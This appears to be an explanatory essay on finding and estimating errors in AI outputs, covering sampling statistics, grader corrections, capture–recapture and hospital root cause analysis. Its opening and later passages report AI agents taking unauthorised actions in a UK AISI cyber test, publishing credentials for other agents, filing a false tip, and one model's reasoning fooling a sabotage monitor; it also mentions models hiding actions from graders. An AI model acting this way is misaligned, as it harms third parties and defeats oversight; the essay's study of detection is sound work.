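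UK AISI first searched all 122 runs of the test, using automated scans and expert readers. It counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They occurred in ten runs, and most were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. The number of errors found is therefore 19 if one counts actions, ten if one counts runs, and only a few if one counts connected episodes. An organisation should decide which of these to count before it starts searching, or it won't be able to compare the result with that of its next search.

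UK AISI then scanned around 40,000 transcripts from past tests, containing close to four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The article does not report what the scan found, and UK AISI's incident report said only that it was auditing past evaluations for comparable behaviour that might have gone unnoticed. Neither source shows whether earlier tests were free of such behaviour.

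The case also shows why searching transcripts may not be enough. One agent deliberately published the login details of its own GitHub account so that other agents taking the test could use it, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. UK AISI worked with GitHub to remove this material and notify the users the agent had contacted. Similarly, a lawyer at the law firm might copy a false citation from an AI-drafted memo into the firm's library of standard clauses. Correcting the memo would leave the copy in place, so the firm would have to search for the invented name everywhere, including in documents that no AI drafted.

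### Telling the people affected

Those affected by an error may be unable to protect themselves until someone tells them about it. Anthropic found its first three incidents on 24 July and began notifying the three organisations on 27 July. By the time it published, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the activity. The law firm's client, who followed the March advice, probably doesn't know that it rests on an invented decision either.

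Notifying others can also improve the investigation. Anthropic's transcript of the false tip could show that the model had submitted a form, but only the site's records could show that the tip had never reached the police. The client may also know things the firm does not, such as whether it passed the advice on to anyone else.

Warnings don't always have to wait for the full result. Once the firm has confirmed the error in the March advice, it can warn that client while it checks the remaining memos. Anthropic published its first results a week after it began searching, and the missed transcripts were one result of that speed. Publishing early was still defensible, since the affected organisations needed to know, but a first report should describe which records the investigators searched and how they chose them.

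### Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers and courts have had to run searches like the law firm's in real cases. The simplest mistake is to correct only the citations that someone has questioned, when a questioned citation is a reason to check the whole document. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance case, a special master (a lawyer appointed to manage part of a case) could not find two of the decisions cited in a brief and asked the law firms about them. The firms filed a new version without those two, but it still contained other AI-generated errors. In his May 2025 order, the special master found that about nine of the original brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way.

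In the Alabama case *Johnson v. Dunn*, a prisoner's lawyers told the federal court in May 2025 that the other side's motions cited decisions that did not exist. The judge couldn't find them either. A partner at Butler Snow, the law firm that filed the motions, admitted that he had added citations from ChatGPT without checking them. The firm then had its filings in other cases checked and hired another firm, Morgan Lewis, for an independent review. The reviewers reported no other invented decisions. In July the judge reprimanded three of the firm's lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, but she did not sanction the firm.

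An outside reviewer has less reason to overlook an embarrassing result, and its report is more persuasive to a court. But it can still miss errors if the review defines "similar" too narrowly. A review that checks only whether every cited decision exists can find no errors even though some filings misstate what those decisions held. Checking the holdings takes much longer, and lawyers are more likely to disagree about whether a filing misstates them.

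In both cases, someone outside the responsible firm caught the first error, and the lawyers had skipped a check that takes minutes. Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look up the citations in a court filing. Nobody has the same incentive to check a memo that only the firm and its client see, so the firm has more reason to search those memos itself.

### Reviewing one clinician's past work

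Hospitals have more experience with look-back reviews than law firms do. After finding a serious error by a radiologist or pathologist, a hospital may have other specialists re-examine that person's earlier cases. This is a search by conditions, in which cases count as similar if the same clinician handled them within a set period. It requires few assumptions about why the clinician went wrong.

Searches of past work can have very different results. At University Hospital Kerry in Ireland, doctors discovered in 2017 that one radiologist had missed several cancers. The hospital reviewed more than 46,000 of his scans and reports and identified 11 patients whose delayed diagnosis had seriously affected their health. A US veterans' hospital in Fayetteville, Arkansas, reviewed nearly 34,000 cases handled by a pathologist who had worked while impaired by alcohol. The reviewers found about 3,000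 errors, several hundred of them major. These figures can't be compared directly, because the Irish figure includes only patients who suffered serious harm, while the American figure includes errors of every size.

A radiologist who knows that a scan comes from a colleague under investigation will probably look harder at it and may report faint shadows that any competent reader would have passed over. Anyone checking AI outputs will have the same problem. Mixing in scans by other radiologists, without telling the reviewer whose they are, shows how many errors the reviewer reports in ordinary work. The law firm could likewise mix in some memos that lawyers wrote without the assistant. If the reviewer finds misstatements of law as often in those, the assistant may not be the problem.

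A hospital can also usually list all of a clinician's cases from its records. But a language model may have produced outputs for thousands of organisations, none of which can see the others' files. If the law firm traces the false citation to the model itself, it can search its own memos and inform the developer, but it cannot find out how many other firms have the same problem.

### What it means to find nothing

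A search may find nothing either because there are no errors or because it can't detect them. To tell which, investigators have to test the search on errors they already know about.

Anthropic's larger scan passed a test of this kind by finding all four known incidents again, but the test was small. A scan that detects only 70 per cent of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time. The known incidents were also probably easier to detect than any unknown ones, because earlier searches had already found them. All four came from exercises built by the same company, so finding them is only weak evidence that the scan would recognise a serious incident in, say, ordinary office work. The test did not include milder cases.

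Another of Anthropic's tests shows that known cases can be useful even when a tool misses them. The company ran new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitors caught the other incidents but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because its reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. A clean result from these monitors would therefore have been least reliable for a model that had persuaded itself to carry out the attack. One possible remedy is to give a second reviewer the actions and tool results without the reasoning. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw each tool result in isolation were much more likely to read it as evidence of a real system than the model had been during its run.

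With only one known error, the law firm must make its own test cases. It can take 40 sound memos, replace a real decision in each with an invented one, and mix them with the others before running the search. The checker shouldn't know which memos have been altered. If the search finds 38 of the 40, a clean result for the real memos is good evidence that few, if any, cite invented decisions. If it finds only 20, the firm should improve the filter before telling clients it has found no further problems.

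The planted errors should resemble the real ones. An invented decision with an absurd name is easier to spot than one with a plausible court, year and page number, and planted errors can leave traces that natural ones lack. The firm could have the assistant write the false citations by giving it searches that return nothing. The firm should also plant some harder errors, such as a real decision cited for the opposite of what it held. The program that looks up case names will miss all of these because the decisions exist, so the firm will know it needs a lawyer to read at least some of the memos in full.

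## Estimating how many errors passed review

An organisation with tens of thousands of AI outputs usually can't read them all, as a law firm with 400 memos could if it had to. But it can estimate how many errors passed review by reading a small, well-chosen sample.

Suppose a benefits office used an AI system to write 50,000 letters last year. Staff reviewed 5,000 before posting them and caught 12 serious errors, such as a wrong appeal deadline. The other 45,000 went out unread. The office wants to know how many serious errors reached claimants in the reviewed letters and how many in the unread ones.

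### Why the caught errors are a poor guide

Twelve errors in 5,000 letters is a rate of 0.24 per cent, which would mean 108 errors among the 45,000 unread letters. That figure is right only if the reviewers noticed every error and the unread letters were much like the reviewed ones, and neither is likely. If staff chose the most complicated cases to review, the unread letters probably have a lower error rate. If they did most of their reviewing in quiet months, the unread letters come mainly from busy months, when the case files may have been less accurate.

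The office can avoid guessing how the two groups differ by drawing a random sample from the unread letters. It numbers all 45,000, has a computer pick 600 so that every letter has the same chance, and has experienced staff check those against the case files. The latest 600 letters, or 600 that a manager considers typical, can't replace a random sample. If a selected letter is missing from the files, staff should look for it before replacing it with another, because letters may go missing for reasons connected with the errors.

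### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose the staff find no serious errors in the 600 letters. The rate could still be above zero, because a small sample can easily contain no examples of a rare error. If the true rate is r, the chance that all 600 letters are sound is (1 − r)⁶⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5 per cent when r is about 0.5 per cent. The office can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than about 0.5 per cent, or about 225 of the 45,000 letters.

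The shortcut is to divide three by the number of letters read. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) presented this "rule of three" to doctors. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who have done a procedure more than 30 times without a disastrous complication. Dividing three by a given error rate gives the sample size needed to rule out that rate.

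| Error rate to rule out | Errors this would mean in 45,000 letters | Letters to read, if none has an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 450 | 300 |
| 0.5% | 225 | 600 |
| 0.1% | 45 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 4 or 5 | 30,000 |

The last figure is too high because the rule doesn't account for how much of the total such a large sample would cover. But the office would still have to read more than 20,000 letters.

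The 0.5 per cent is a pessimistic limit, and using it as an estimate leads to mistakes. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such limits compounds the pessimism. If the office had ten equally common templates and found no errors in 600 letters from each, adding up the ten limits would give 225 errors. Pooling the 6,000 clean letters would instead limit the overall rate to about 0.05 per cent, or 22 errors. Comparing a limit with an estimate can also mislead. A new template with no errors in 60 letters has an upper limit of 5 per cent, but that doesn't make it ten times worse than an old one with an estimated rate of 0.5 per cent.

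If the staff had found three errors in the 600 letters, the estimated error rate would be 0.5 per cent, or 225 escaped errors among the unread letters. The exact 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.5 per cent, or about 45 to 650 unread letters. At the lower rate, a sample of 600 would contain three or more errors only about one time in 40, and at the higher rate it would contain three or fewer equally rarely. The range is wide, but it may be enough to decide whether to recheck every letter.

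The office should set the sample size in advance. If it finds an error and keeps reading until the error rate looks acceptable, the usual confidence limits on that rate are no longer valid.

### Errors that reviewers read and missed

Everything so far assumes that whoever reads a letter notices every error in it. If reviewers catch only a share s of the errors, the number they missed is

missed = caught × (1 − s) / s

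With a catch rate of 60 per cent, the 12 errors caught in the 5,000 reviewed letters imply about 20 in all, so about eight escaped. Even if 60 per cent is exactly right, the number missed could, by chance, be anywhere from about two to 17. With a catch rate of 40 per cent, the best estimate would be 18 missed errors.

The same correction applies to the sample of unread letters. If the staff who read it also catch 60 per cent of errors, the three they found imply about five, and the estimate for the 45,000 letters rises from 225 to 375. Finding no errors in a sample is also weaker evidence, because reading 600 letters at that catch rate is equivalent to reading only 360 perfectly.

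The office can measure the catch rate by planting errors in the ordinary review queue, as the law firm can to test its search. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 drafts with a false deadline or amount, the catch rate is 60 per cent, with an exact confidence interval from about 45 to 74 per cent. The number of real errors that escaped review could then range from about four to 15, without allowing for chance variation in the real errors. The office also needs to keep a list of the altered drafts and stop any that pass review from being posted.

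A catch rate measured with planted errors applies to errors like the planted ones. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker for research papers found 60 per cent of 90 planted mistakes, but its rate varied from 54 per cent for faulty cross-references to 67 per cent for mistakes in formulas. Catch rates can differ more between obvious and subtle errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that almost every system tested caught more blatant errors than subtle ones. The best found 57 to 73 per cent of the subtlest errors, while the weakest missed more than 95 per cent of even the blatant ones.

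Missing text is especially hard to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. The benefits office may therefore find it harder to catch a letter that leaves out the right to appeal than one with the wrong appeal date, so it should plant both kinds of error.

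Planting too many errors can raise the catch rate it is meant to measure. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short briefs about company accounts and could look up the true figures one at a time. The test counted each lookup as three minutes spent and each escaped error as ten hours lost, so checking all nine figures took 27 minutes and was worthwhile only if more than 4.5 per cent of briefs were faulty. The model checked more when it was told the error rate was higher. In another test, it caught 32 per cent of planted errors with one lookup, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine. People may respond differently, but a reviewer who keeps finding false deadlines will probably start checking them.

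### How often people miss AI errors

Doctors in one simulation missed most of the errors in messages an AI had drafted for them. Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites to edit 18 draft replies to patients, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. At least 65 per cent of the doctors missed each error, and 35 to 45 per cent sent the faulty drafts unedited, as Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports. One draft treated a child's symptoms as a stomach bug when they pointed to a dangerous complication of diabetes, and only five doctors noticed. Only one doctor corrected all four faulty drafts, although 90 per cent said they trusted the AI's performance.

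If the benefits office's reviewers also caught at most 35 per cent of errors, the 12 they caught would imply that they missed at least 22 others.

Wrong advice from an AI can also make experts worse at a task they normally do well. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

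Twelve of the next 40 suggestions were wrong, a far higher rate than most offices would tolerate. If reviewers relax as errors become rarer, as Biro and colleagues suggest, catch rates in ordinary work could be even lower. But the messages were simulated and put no real patients at risk, so the doctors may have read less carefully than usual.

Review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, cites a result where human editing reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Those notes had so many errors that nobody could have assumed they were sound, and anyone who had been in the room could check the text against their memory. A clerk reading a fluent letter about a stranger's case has neither advantage. Published catch rates therefore differ too much for the office to rely on them, so it has to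 measure its own.

### Correcting for an imperfect grader

The office could instead have a model grader read all 45,000 unread letters. Suppose it flags 900, or 2 per cent. The true error rate could be higher or lower, because the grader misses some errors and flags some sound letters.

Let r be the true rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The flagged share F is made up of the faulty letters the grader catches and the sound ones it wrongly flags:

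F = Se × r + (1 − Sp) × (1 − r)

Collecting the terms in r gives F = (Se + Sp − 1) × r + (1 − Sp), and so

r = (F + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for model graders. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99, the true rate is 0.01/0.79, or about 1.3 per cent, which is about 570 faulty letters. The grader flagged about 456 of those, along with 444 sound letters.

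With a specificity of 0.98, the estimate is zero, because a grader that wrongly flags 2 per cent of sound letters would produce 900 flags even if every letter were sound. At 0.97 the formula gives a negative rate, which is impossible, so at least one input must be wrong. When errors are rare, the accuracy of the estimate depends almost entirely on how well the office knows the specificity.

A specificity that sounds high may still be too low. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a grader to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of a paper made the same point. The grader had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 when checked against labelled pairs. A grader with that specificity would flag 3.2 per cent of the letters even if none had an error, which is more than the 2 per cent in the example.

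The office has to estimate both figures from letters whose true state it knows, and these estimates have errors of their own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include them in the standard error:

√[F(1 − F)/n + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + r² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)

Here n is the number of letters graded, m₀ the number of known sound letters and m₁ the number of known faulty ones. With 1,000 sound letters and 100 faulty ones, the standard error is about 0.41 percentage points, so the rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.1 per cent. About 93 per cent of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity, so adding more known sound letters would narrow this range, while grading another million letters would hardly change it.

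With this much labelling, the grader may not be worth using. If staff instead read 1,100 random letters themselves and made no mistakes, the standard error would be about 0.34 points, lower than with the grader. Lee and colleagues derived a formula for when each approach is more precise, given the same amount of human labelling. A grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 90 per cent is more precise than human reading alone only if between about 17 and 83 per cent of outputs are faulty. For an error rate near 1 per cent, sensitivity and specificity would both have to be about 99 per cent. None of the seven graders they tested on one set of human preferences was accurate enough to improve on human labelling alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

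Most offices can deal with false alarms more simply by having someone read the 900 flagged letters. If the reader confirms 456 as faulty, the specificity no longer matters, and dividing 456 by the sensitivity of 0.80 gives an estimate of 570 faulty letters in total.

### When the grader flags nothing

If a grader never flags anything, no correction can recover the true error rate from its results. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore, with an automatic check meant to stop faulty versions from being released. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the check flagged none, while a human reader confirmed 23 defects, such as problems with the contents of a customer's cart. Because F is zero for this batch, the Rogan–Gladen formula can't give an error rate above zero.

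The model behind the check could detect these problems, and in a later set of 220 conversations it noted suspected bugs in 125. But its scoring sheet had categories only for the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of its 114 notes about carts and order confirmation under brand voice. Those scores didn't affect the result anyway, because the check failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a fixed rule. The benefits office should therefore run some letters with known errors through its whole process, from the grader's first reading to the list that staff see.

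### Combining the grader with human readers

Prediction-powered inference, a more recent method, doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. People read a random sample, the grader reads everything, and the office uses the difference between them on the sample to correct the grader's overall rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the formula in a form equivalent to

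estimate = H + λ × (F − f)

H is the share of the sample that people found faulty, f is the share of the sample that the grader flagged, and F is the share it flagged overall. λ is the weight given to the grader.

Suppose the staff find ten errors in 600 letters, or 1.67 per cent, and the grader flags 15 of the same letters, or 2.5 per cent. The grader flags only 2 per cent of the unread letters, so the sample probably contains more faulty letters than usual. With λ at 1 the estimate falls to 1.17 per cent, and with λ at 0.5 it falls to 1.42 per cent. For this grader, which is right about half the time when it flags a letter, a λ near 0.5 gives the most precise estimate. That estimate is about as precise as one based on people reading 1,000 letters without the grader.

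*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, even if the grader is badly biased. A suitable λ can also keep the estimate at least as precise as human reading alone, though a poor grader adds little precision. The Rogan–Gladen correction is more sensitive to a poor grader, because its denominator approaches zero as the grader gets closer to guessing, which makes the estimate very unstable.

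However, the sample has to be representative of the letters in question. Lee and colleagues showed that prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the labelled outputs have a different error rate from the rest, for example because people collected them to study the grader's mistakes. The Rogan–Gladen correction stays unbiased in that case, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. Prediction-powered inference is usually the better choice for an office that can draw a fresh random sample. If an office has only last year's labelled letters, Rogan–Gladen is better, though the office should check that the grader's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed since then.

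### Reading what the filter cleared

In the example, about 114 of the 44,100 letters that the grader cleared contain an error. A random sample of 600 cleared letters would contain one or two errors on average, but about one time in five it would contain none, so a single clean sample is weak evidence that few errors passed review. If the sample contained two, the office would estimate 147 errors among the cleared letters. Adding the 456 errors confirmed among the flagged letters gives a total of about 600, and the office doesn't have to assume anything about the grader's sensitivity to calculate it.

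AI developers use similar audits. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that takes a random sample of the activity its first filter clears and reviews it more closely.

Reading unflagged cases also reveals kinds of error that the grader cannot detect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60 per cent of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target by following up its flags alone, and 25 did so by combining this with ordinary review. When it flagged every detectable error, the numbers were 21 and 27. The combined approach still did better because there were some errors the AI could not detect. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, but the reason for the difference should apply more widely.

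### Two searches of the same letters

An office can also estimate how many errors it has missed by searching the same letters twice. Suppose a second team checks the original drafts of the 5,000 reviewed letters without knowing what the first team found. It finds ten errors, eight of which are among the first team's 12. The second team therefore found eight of 12 known errors, or two thirds. If it found two thirds of all the errors, its ten imply a total of 15:

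total = 12 × 10 / 8 = 15

The two teams have found 14 different errors between them. Chapman's estimator, which statisticians often use with small numbers, gives a total of (13 × 11)/9 − 1 = 14.9, so about one error is still missing.

The method, called capture–recapture, comes from counting animals. According to Webster and Kemp's *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012), Petersen devised it in 1896 to estimate how many fish migrated into a Danish fjord. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how Eick and colleagues later applied it to software inspection, treating the defects each inspector found as a catch.

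The total of 15 is lower than the earlier estimate of 20, which came from a catch rate of 60 per cent on planted errors. Chance could explain the gap, because the second search tests the first team on only ten errors. But capture–recapture also assumes that errors found in one search are no more or less likely than others to be found in the other search. In practice, both teams tend to notice the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, so their lists overlap too much and the total comes out too low. The planted errors may also have been harder to spot than the real ones.

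The estimate can also be too high. If one team checks dates and the other checks amounts, their lists will hardly overlap even if both do their work perfectly. False alarms also raise the estimate, because when one team wrongly marks a sound letter as faulty, the other is unlikely to list it too. Someone should therefore confirm each error before it is counted. Webster and Kemp found that the usual formulas often underestimate even in theory, and that they led to substantial mistakes in some published applications.

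In a separate check, Zhang, Wang and Lei had two people independently label 80 of the ordering agent's conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in nine, with eight in common. The formula gives about 17 faulty conversations, one more than the 16 that at least one person had marked. That is probably too low, since some defects may have been hard for both people to see. Litvak's seven omissions are an extreme case, because no system found them and so comparing any two systems' lists could not have revealed them.

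### Rare and clustered errors

When some letters are riskier than others, sampling each group separately usually finds more errors. Suppose 5,000 of the unread letters concern complicated cases and 40,000 are standard. The office reads 300 of each and finds six errors among the complicated letters and one among the standard ones. It can't just divide seven by 600, which would suggest 525 errors, because it deliberately read too many complicated letters. It has to scale up each group by itself:

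5,000 × 6/300 + 40,000 × 1/300 = 100 + 133 = 233

The single error in a standard letter accounts for more than half of the estimated total and most of its uncertainty. The office should read more of the complicated letters if it mainly wants to find and fix errors, or more of the standard ones if it wants a better estimate of the total.

Errors may also come in clusters. Suppose an office sends 180 letters on each of the year's 250 working days, and a failed database update puts the wrong deadline into every letter sent on one of those days. A random sample of 600 letters from the whole year would have about a 91 per cent chance of including at least one faulty letter. If the staff saved time by reading every letter from three randomly chosen days, they would read 540 letters but have only a 1.2 per cent chance of finding the faulty batch. Letters from the same day share causes of error,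 so the tenth letter read from a day adds much less information than the first.

An office that samples whole days must allow for errors clustering within days when it calculates its estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* dealt with a similar problem by repeatedly resampling whole papers, along with all their pairs of comments, to see how much the estimate varied. When the office finds a clustered error, it should also read the neighbouring letters, but leave any additional errors it finds there out of the estimated rate.

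When errors are too rare to appear in any sample small enough to review, rerunning the requests can reveal more than rereading the letters, because a request that produced a sound letter may produce an error when run again. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each request was to produce a dangerous output, such as instructions for making chlorine gas. They then used the riskiest requests in a small set to forecast how risky the riskiest requests in a much larger set would be.

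The researchers converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plotted it against the logarithm of the share of requests that scored at least as high. The points for the highest scores fall roughly on a straight line, so they fitted a line to the top ten and extended it. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. They were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

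Even if each request is unlikely to cause an error, the chance of at least one error can be large across many requests. It equals one minus the product of (1 − p) over all the requests, where p is each request's chance of error. If each of 45,000 requests has one chance in 100,000 of producing a disastrous letter, the chance of at least one such letter is about 36 per cent.

The benefits office could use the method to decide whether a system is safe enough for next year's letters, but not to find out how many bad letters went out last year. It would need the same model and complete copies of the requests. Running 1,000 requests 100 times each would produce 100,000 letters to grade. Jones and colleagues could often avoid this grading by reading the probability of a specific output directly from the model, but a wrong deadline can be worded in many ways. Their forecasts also rely on only ten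 scores and assume that future requests resemble those tested.

### When sampling cannot help

If one letter in five million would cause a disaster, a random sample of 600 has about one chance in 8,000 of including it. The office would need to read 95 per cent of the letters to have a 95 per cent chance of reading that one. A sample can show that such errors are uncommon, but an office that sends enough letters may still send one. It needs to check every letter for that particular danger, much as Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of stored transcripts for break-ins.

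A larger sample doesn't help when faulty output looks sound to reviewers. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of errors, the office can adjust its estimate for the errors they miss. If they catch none of a certain kind, a sample of 600 and a sample of 45,000 will both show no errors of that kind. This could happen by accident, when a letter gives a plausible but false reason for a decision. It could also happen because a model has learned to write what its graders approve of, or because it is hiding something it did.

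Planted errors won't reveal the problem unless whoever plants them can disguise them equally well. A better test is to compare the letter with something the AI could not influence. For example, checking every appeal date against the case record would catch a false date in even the most convincing letter, provided the AI had no permission to edit the record.

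## Whether investigations prevent repeat errors

Investigating an error takes time that an organisation could spend on other safeguards, so it matters whether investigations prevent later errors. For AI, the published evidence is mostly developers' accounts of their own fixes. Medicine has a longer record. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has required a root cause analysis after the most serious events since 1997, and researchers have studied the results.

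### Staff usually work around problems

Most problems never reach an investigation. Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, followed 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours and saw 194 failures. Twenty-eight were errors, such as forgetting a patient's medicines for a whole shift. The other 166 were problems, in which a nurse usually lacked the supplies, equipment or information to do a task.

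For 93 per cent of the problems, the nurse did only what was needed to carry on. One who ran out of clean linen took several sets from another unit, which could leave that unit short. Only 7 per cent of responses drew attention to the problem, even though Tucker and Edmondson included cases where the nurse simply told a manager or the department responsible.

The nurses had good reasons to work around failures. They had patients waiting, and most of those interviewed about this felt gratified when they got past an obstacle. But coping with failures took an average of 33 minutes of each eight-hour shift, and the same failures could recur the next day. Tucker and Edmondson had mostly chosen hospitals known for excellent nursing, so the pattern may be at least as strong elsewhere.

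Asking an AI assistant for a new draft is even easier than fetching linen, so a law firm will probably hear about few of its near misses unless lawyers can record one in seconds, for example with a button that saves the transcript and their correction.

### Weak remedies and repeated events

When hospitals do investigate, they often choose remedies that depend on people being more careful. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 302 analyses that a large US teaching hospital carried out between 2001 and 2008. The hospital's teams proposed 499 solutions across 106 of them. Training made up 20 per cent of the solutions, changes to a process 19.6 per cent and reinforcement of existing policies 15.2 per cent. Changes to the physical environment or computer systems made up less than 10 per cent. After surgical staff left a sponge inside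 a patient, one team decided that the policy on counting sponges was "effective as written", blamed human error, and proposed reminding staff of the policy.

The same kinds of event kept happening. The 302 cases included 25 objects left inside patients and nine procedures at the wrong site. Kellogg and colleagues blame the repeats on the weak solutions, which is plausible, but their study can't show it. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, so 25 objects in eight years is roughly one per 11,000 operations, but nobody knows how many there would have been without the investigations.

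*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a case in which the remedy missed the cause. A surgeon put the wrong lens into a patient's eye after an assistant had brought a second lens into the operating room. The investigators identified the presence of two lenses as a cause. The hospital responded with a protocol making the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens, along with training, better documentation and a poster about double checks. A year later, another patient at the hospital received the wrong lens, and this time the surgeon had chosen it. A rule allowing only one lens in the room would have addressed the cause the investigators had found.

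Peerally and colleagues cite estimates that hospitals carry out only 45 to 70 per cent of the actions their investigations recommend.

### Investigations followed by fewer errors

Two reviews reach different conclusions about whether root cause analysis makes care safer. *How much of root cause analysis translates into improved patient safety* (Martín-Delgado, Martínez-García and colleagues, 2020) found 21 relevant studies, only two of which could to some extent link root cause analysis to safer care. *Does root cause analysis improve patient safety* (Shah, Falconer and Cimiotti, 2022) found ten studies from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), all of which reported improvements. The VA employs a safety manager at each hospital and has a national centre that collects the reports, so its investigations may be better than most. But all ten studies were retrospective and measured success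 in different ways, and hospitals may be more likely to publish successes. Kellogg and colleagues knew of no trial that had tested root cause analysis.

The VA's work on suicide in its mental health units is among the best evidence that investigations help prevent repeat errors. A review of root cause analyses had linked these deaths to physical hazards in patients' rooms. The VA turned the finding into a checklist, and in November 2007 it ordered hospitals to inspect the units regularly and report the hazards they found and removed. Mills and Watts report in *A Checklist to Identify Inpatient Suicide Hazards in Veterans Affairs Hospitals* that 113 facilities identified 7,642 hazards in the project's first year and dealt with 5,834. This was an extent review, because the hospitals looked for the same cause in rooms where nobody had died.

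*Sustained Effectiveness of the Mental Health Environment of Care Checklist* (Watts, Shiner and colleagues, 2016) reports 24 suicides on these units between 2000 and the introduction of the checklist, and five from then until 2015. The rate fell from 4.2 to 0.74 per 100,000 admissions. It had already been falling, from 6.1 in 2002 to 2.4 in 2007, so the checklist may not account for the whole drop. But if the rate had stayed at its 2007 level, about 15 patients would have died over the next eight years, three times the actual number.

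An earlier study of the programme had a rough comparison group. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* reports that the suicide rate fell by 62 per cent at VA hospitals and by an estimated 21 per cent at others. But Watts and colleagues acknowledge that the VA may have begun admitting lower-risk patients, or that some deaths may only have been delayed until after discharge. They think the effect lasted because the hospitals changed the rooms, whereas the effect of training wears off.

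Another VA study gives weaker support for the same idea. Mills, Neily and colleagues (2008), in *Effective interventions and implementation strategies to reduce adverse drug events*, examined 993 actions that hospitals had planned after medication errors and asked safety managers how well each had worked. Among the 560 actions that hospitals had fully carried out and measured, managers were less likely to report a much better outcome after training and more likely to report improvement after changes to equipment or computers. Both correlations were small (about −0.12 and 0.10), and the managers were judging their own hospitals' work.

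### When a near miss feels like a success

People may see no need to investigate an error that did no harm. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that managers judge near misses as successes and feel safer after them. In one experiment, participants had to decide whether to keep driving a simulated Mars rover in bad weather. Everyone saw data on how often the equipment failed, but only one group learned about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to keep driving.

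In a later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and made riskier decisions. When a firm records a near miss, it could counter this by stating how close the error came to doing harm, for example, "The memo was due to go to the client at five, and nobody else would have checked it."

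Dillon and Tinsley count an error caught in time as a near miss only if chance helped prevent a failure. If the law firm looks up every citation, catching an invented court decision is some evidence that the check works. But if the lawyer looked it up only because a meeting had been cancelled, the firm has learned only that its AI assistant invents decisions.

### When the cause looks obvious afterwards

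Knowing how an event ended can also distort an investigation. In Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, students read short accounts of events such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes for each. One group estimated how likely each outcome was. Four other groups made the same estimates after reading which outcome had occurred, but three of these groups had been given a false outcome.

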